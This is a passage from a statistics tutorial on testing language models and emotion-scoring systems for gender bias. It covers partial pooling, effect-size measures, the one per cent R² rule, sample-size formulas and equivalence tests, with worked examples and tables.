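| 0.012 | 3.00 | Yes | 0.0100 | 0.0041 to 0.0159 |
| 0.011 | 2.75 | Yes | 0.0095 | 0.0036 to 0.0154 |
| 0.009 | 2.25 | No | 0.0085 | 0.0026 to 0.0144 |
| 0.007 | 1.75 | No | 0.0075 | 0.0016 to 0.0134 |
| 0.004 | 1.00 | No | 0.0060 | 0.0001 to 0.0119 |
| −0.002 | −0.50 | No | 0.0030 | −0.0029 to 0.0089 |

The model shrinks the largest gap by almost a quarter, which is a sensible precaution for a researcher who plans to highlight it. But six intervals now exclude zero, whereas only three gaps are significant after Holm's correction. The model uses evidence from the other templates to pull the estimates towards 0.008, so even an observed gap of 0.004, only one standard error from zero, gets an interval that barely excludes zero. This is reasonable if the templates are alike, but it doesn't control the family-wise error rate, and a researcher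 who has promised such control still needs a correction.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they treat w as known. With seven templates, the standard deviation of the true gaps could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.012, so w could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If w is 0, every template has a gap of 0.008, and if w is 0.9, the observed gaps need hardly any adjustment. A Bayesian analysis can average over these possibilities, but with so few templates the result will depend partly on the researcher's prior assumptions about how much the gaps vary.

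Partial pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes the templates. In BERT-large's results for empathy, pulling the direct and indirect templates towards a common mean would make both estimates worse. The model should include the type of template as a fixed effect and pool within each type, although there is little to pool with only two indirect templates. It should also include terms for the person pairs that the templates share, or a gap caused by an unlucky choice of pairs will look like a general one.

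## How large must a gap be, and when can a model be called unbiased?

A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter, and a model with no significant average gap can still treat the male and female versions of many sentences very differently. To call a model unbiased, a researcher has to decide how small a gap must be to ignore and then show that the true gap is smaller, which a non-significant t-test doesn't do.

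### Significance and size in the 2018 results

Kiritchenko and Mohammad split each system's pairs into those with a higher female score and those with a higher male score, then averaged the gaps (female minus male) within each set. The table gives the two averages, in that order, for each group of systems.

| Task | Women significantly higher | Men significantly higher | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
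| Anger | 0.019 / −0.014 | 0.010 / −0.017 | 0.042 / −0.043 |
| Fear | 0.019 / −0.014 | 0.015 / −0.025 | 0.041 / −0.043 |
| Joy | 0.024 / −0.016 | 0.008 / −0.016 | 0.048 / −0.049 |
| Sadness | 0.023 / −0.016 | 0.011 / −0.018 | 0.040 / −0.042 |
| Valence | 0.023 / −0.013 | 0.012 / −0.014 | 0.020 / −0.018 |

In the systems with a significant gap, these averages were at most 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The mean gaps over all pairs were smaller, because each of these averages leaves out the pairs with a gap in the opposite direction. If 80 per cent of a system's pairs had a gap of 0.019 and the rest had a gap of −0.014, its mean gap would be 0.012.

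On the four emotion tasks, the systems without a significant gap had individual gaps about twice as large as those of the other systems, but the positive and negative gaps nearly cancelled out. A mean gap had to reach about a tenth of the gaps' standard deviation to be significant, so the large spread also made a mean gap harder to detect. Most of the systems without a significant gap also rated the competition's tweets inaccurately, so their results may reflect erratic scoring rather than equal treatment. The largest gap for any single pair was 0.34.

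A non-significant result can also come from too little data. Most of these systems showed no significant gap when tested on only the 44 neutral pairs, but they had not become any fairer.

Opposite gaps can also follow a pattern. Suppose a system scores women's anger 0.05 above men's and women's fear 0.05 below men's, with equally many sentences for each emotion. The mean gap is zero, so adding more pairs would not help a pooled t-test detect the gaps. Calculating a separate mean for each emotion would show them.

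The average size of the gaps, ignoring sign, would also reveal large gaps that cancel out in an ordinary average. But this average is above zero even for a system whose scores vary with word choice for reasons other than gender. A researcher can check for this by swapping two words of the same gender, such as "my uncle" and "my brother". If these swaps change the scores as much as swaps between genders do, the large individual gaps are weak evidence of a gender effect.

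### Raw gaps, standardised gaps and variance explained

The six constructed pairs from the first example have a mean gap of 0.02 (female minus male). This gap can look large or small depending on the measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | | 0.02 |
| Gap relative to the spread of the gaps | 0.02 / 0.0179 | 1.12 |
| Gap relative to the spread of the scores | 0.02 / 0.245 | 0.08 |
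| Share of the variance in scores explained by gender (R²) | 0.0001 / 0.0500 | 0.2% |

The standardised gap describes how consistent the gap is across pairs, and together with the number of pairs it determines the test's power. It can be large even when the gap is trivial. If a program scored women about 0.001 higher in nearly every pair, with a standard deviation of the differences of 0.0005, the standardised gap would be 2.

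The last two measures compare the gap with all the variation in the scores, most of which comes from the emotion words. If all the words had expressed a similar intensity and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same 0.02 gap would have explained 3.8 per cent of the variance instead of 0.2 per cent.

The raw gap is the easiest measure to relate to consequences, because the consequences depend on how people use the score. Suppose a support desk prioritizes messages with an anger score above 0.7, and men's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The desk then prioritizes 9.1 per cent of men's messages. If women's scores are 0.02 higher, it prioritizes 11.5 per cent of women's messages, about a quarter more.

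Small gaps can also accumulate over repeated decisions. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* replicated a simulation in which slightly lower performance ratings gradually hold women back. The men's advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to develop, and it required a constant rating gap, equal variation within each gender, and a low rate of departures unrelated to performance. A gap of 0.02 could therefore be harmless in one application and serious in another.

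### The one per cent rule

In their study of gender and personality traits, Shrestha and colleagues call a model unbiased if its gap is not significant or if gender explains less than 1 per cent of the variance in the scores (R² below 0.01). They count an R² from 0.01 to 0.09 as a small bias and one from 0.09 to 0.25 as a medium bias. These bands come from Jacob Cohen's 1988 book on statistical power in the behavioural sciences, so they are not based on the harm a language model might do.

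Considering a gap's size at all is better than relying on significance alone. With thousands of sentences, 29 of the 36 gaps in the smaller models were significant, but only ten reached an R² of 0.01.

R² depends on more than the gap. Shrestha and colleagues calculated it with *partR2* (Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth, 2021), a program that estimates how much variance a single predictor explains in a mixed model. According to *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models*, the usual R² for the fixed effects of such a model is the variance they explain divided by the sum of all the variance components. Here that sum includes the variation between templates and between trait words. A researcher who adds more varied templates can therefore turn a "small bias" into "unbiased" without changing the gap.

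Under this rule, a model with a larger gap can also count as less biased. For emotional stability, DistilBERT has a gap (male minus female) of −0.21 and counts as slightly biased, while ALBERT-large has a gap of −0.56 and counts as unbiased. If these scores use natural logarithms, the trait typically raises the probability of the female word 1.23 times as much as that of the male word in DistilBERT, and 1.75 times as much in ALBERT-large. ALBERT-large has a lower R² only because its scores vary much more for other reasons.

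The other part of the rule counts every non-significant gap as unbiased, so a model with a real gap is more likely to pass when the study is small. In the earlier constructed example with six templates and a true mean gap of 0.005, the test had about 40 per cent power, so the model would pass as unbiased in about 60 per cent of studies.

The cut-off also does not account for the uncertainty in R². BERT-large counts as unbiased for openness with an R² of 0.009, although that could hardly be distinguished from 0.011 with these data. Shrestha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for R², so they could have required the whole interval to lie below 0.01. A limit on the raw gap would be better still, because it would not depend on how varied the sentences are.

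### How many pairs a test needs

The number of independent pairs needed to detect a gap depends on the gap's size, the standard deviation s of the gaps, the significance level and the desired power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired data:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / gap)²

Here z₁ is the cut-off for significance and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. At the 0.05 level, z₁ is 1.96, so detecting a gap of 0.01 when s is 0.03 takes (2.80 × 3)² = 70.6, or about 71 pairs. At the 0.05/47 level, z₁ is 3.27 and detecting the same gap takes about 153 pairs. The formula uses the normal distribution, and a t-test needs two more pairs in the first case and about five more in the second.

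Correcting for 47 tests multiplies the required number of pairs by 2.16. Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11 for 40 comparisons between language models. The factor grows slowly, and is only 2.8 even at a significance threshold of 0.05/438. Halving the gap to be detected has a larger effect, always quadrupling the number of pairs needed.

These pairs must be independent. In the earlier constructed example, 220 gaps from 11 person pairs and 20 emotion words gave only as much information as 21 independent gaps. With the same 20 words, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 33 person pairs if the claim is limited to those words, and about 55 if it also covers other words.

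Rearranged, the formula also gives the smallest gap that a finished study could reliably have detected, which is 2.8 standard errors for 80 per cent power at the 0.05 level. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports the smallest detectable change for selected comparisons that showed little or no change. Kaplan tested whether extra training made models more self-interested, using 30 questions in six wordings each and treating the question as the independent unit. The smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers.

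A power calculation should use a gap chosen in advance. If the researcher uses the observed gap, the result only restates the p-value. For a gap that is just significant at the 0.05 level, the calculation will always give about 50 per cent power. Kotawala found a difference between two models with a p-value of 0.049 on a test of about 10,000 questions. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken about twice as many questions.

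### Are the usual datasets too small?

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argues that most datasets for measuring bias can identify only the most extreme cases. Suppose a program that links pronouns to people is 5 percentage points more accurate when a sentence fits a gender stereotype. Ethayarajh estimates that it would take 11,903 sentences to show with 95 per cent confidence that this difference is not due to chance. WinoBias, the largest such dataset at the time, had 3,160 sentences, enough to confirm only a difference of at least 9.75 points.

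The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample mean lies far from the true mean. It needs only the variance and the largest possible value of a single observation, so it holds for any sample size and any shape of distribution. For this example it becomes

n > (2 × variance + 4/3 × gap) × 3.689 / gap²

Ethayarajh assumes the largest possible variance, which is 4. But each sentence contributes 0 to the estimate if the program gets it right, and 2 or −2 if it gets it wrong, so the variance is about four times the error rate. It reaches 4 only if the program gets every sentence wrong, and then there can be no difference in accuracy. The table shows the results for an error rate of 20 per cent.

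| Assumptions | Sentences needed for an observed gap of 5 points |
|---|---|
| Largest possible variance, Bernstein's inequality | 11,903 |
| 20% errors, Bernstein's inequality | 2,452 |
| 20% errors, normal approximation | 1,226 |
| 20% errors, matched pairs, normal approximation | 300 (150 pairs) |

The 3,160 sentences of WinoBias would be enough, even by Bernstein's inequality, if the error rate were below about 26 per cent. The last row assumes that each sentence has a counterpart that differs only in gender, and that the program gets exactly one of the two right in 10 per cent of pairs. Ethayarajh's method treats all sentences as unrelated, so it cannot benefit from pairing.

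These numbers are enough to make an observed gap of 5 points significant. A researcher would need about twice as many to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size. An observed gap of 1 point would need about 3,800 matched pairs to be significant, under the assumptions of the last row. Ethayarajh's warning is therefore sound for small biases, but the figure of 11,903 is far too high for a typical template test.

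### Showing that a gap is small

Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test on a sample can show that a gap is exactly zero. But a test can show that the gap is too small to matter. To do this, the researcher chooses the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and tests the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large.

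This takes two one-sided tests. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a researcher has 71 independent pairs with a mean gap of 0.002 (female minus male) and a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is then 0.0036.

- The first null hypothesis is that the mean gap is 0.01 or more, which gives t = (0.002 − 0.01) / 0.0036 = −2.2.
- The second is that it is −0.01 or less, which gives t = (0.002 + 0.01) / 0.0036 = 3.4.

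Both test statistics are beyond the one-sided cut-off of 1.67 at the 0.05 level, so the researcher rejects both hypotheses and concludes that the gap is smaller than 0.01 in either direction. The researcher does not need to correct for multiple tests, because this conclusion requires rejecting both hypotheses.

Knopov and Shvai (2026) prove in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that this procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.004 to 0.008. It is a 90 per cent interval rather than 95 because each one-sided test allows a 5 per cent error rate.

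The next table adds four more constructed results with the same standard deviation and margin.

| Pairs | Mean gap | 90 per cent interval | Significant gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.020 | 0.014 to 0.026 | Yes | Gap shown, and larger than the margin |
| 71 | 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.014 | Yes | Gap shown, but its importance undecided |
| 1,600 | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.005 | Yes | Gap shown, and shown to be small |
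| 71 | 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | No | Gap shown to be small |
| 11 | 0.002 | −0.014 to 0.018 | No | Undecided |

An ordinary t-test would not distinguish between the last two rows, although only the fourth supports calling the model unbiased in this sense. It would also classify the model in the third row as biased, despite strong evidence that the gap is well below the margin.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes a similar rule for audits of insurance prices. A company passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and otherwise gets the verdict "insufficient information". The company therefore bears the burden of proof and can no longer pass by supplying too little data.

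Showing that a gap is small takes at least as much data as detecting one. With an equivalence margin of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03, 80 per cent power requires about 78 pairs if the true gap is exactly zero, and about 223 if it is 0.005. Small studies may have no realistic chance of showing equivalence. Knopov and Shvai describe a comparison of two training methods whose accuracy measures differed by less than 0.006, with a margin of 0.01. Each method had two training runs, so the chance of demonstrating equivalence was about 3 per cent. Even if the methods were identical, an 80 per cent chance would have required about 12 runs of each.

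### Choosing the margin

The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any gap counts as small if the margin is wide enough. Margins sometimes come from laws or regulations, such as the 5 per cent price difference that Huang and Hooker take from a draft Colorado regulation. They can also be based on the precision of human judgement. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

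A researcher who did not fix a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin that would contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results exclusion bounds rather than demonstrations of equivalence. One of its comparisons had an estimated difference of −0.08 standard deviations but a bound of 0.43, so the study treats it as inconclusive. Readers can compare such a bound with the margin they consider acceptable.

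*Relative Bias* (2025) sets the margin by multiplying the standard deviation of other language models' average bias scores by an adjustable constant. It then tests whether the new model's score falls within that margin of their mean. The test is easier to pass when the comparison models differ more. A model that passes may share a gender gap with all the others, so passing shows only that its bias is not unusual among them.

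### Which gap has to be small?

As with the t-test, the standard error has to match the claim. For the seven constructed template averages in the previous section, with a mean gap of 0.008, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.012. The gap is significant because the interval excludes zero, and it is smaller than a margin of 0.02 because the whole interval lies within that margin. If the claim also covers new person pairs, the interval widens to between −0.003 and 0.019. It still fits within 0.02, but the gap is no longer significant. With a margin of 0.01, both intervals would extend past the margin, so we could not tell from either whether the gap is small enough.

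An equivalence test of the mean also misses gaps that cancel out. The constructed system that scores women 0.05 higher on anger and 0.05 lower on fear would pass easily with enough data. To avoid this, the researcher can test each emotion separately and call the system unbiased only if it passes every test.

This again needs no correction, but it needs more data. With four emotions, we need about 115 independent pairs per emotion instead of 78 to have an 80 per cent chance that all four tests succeed, even if every true gap is zero.
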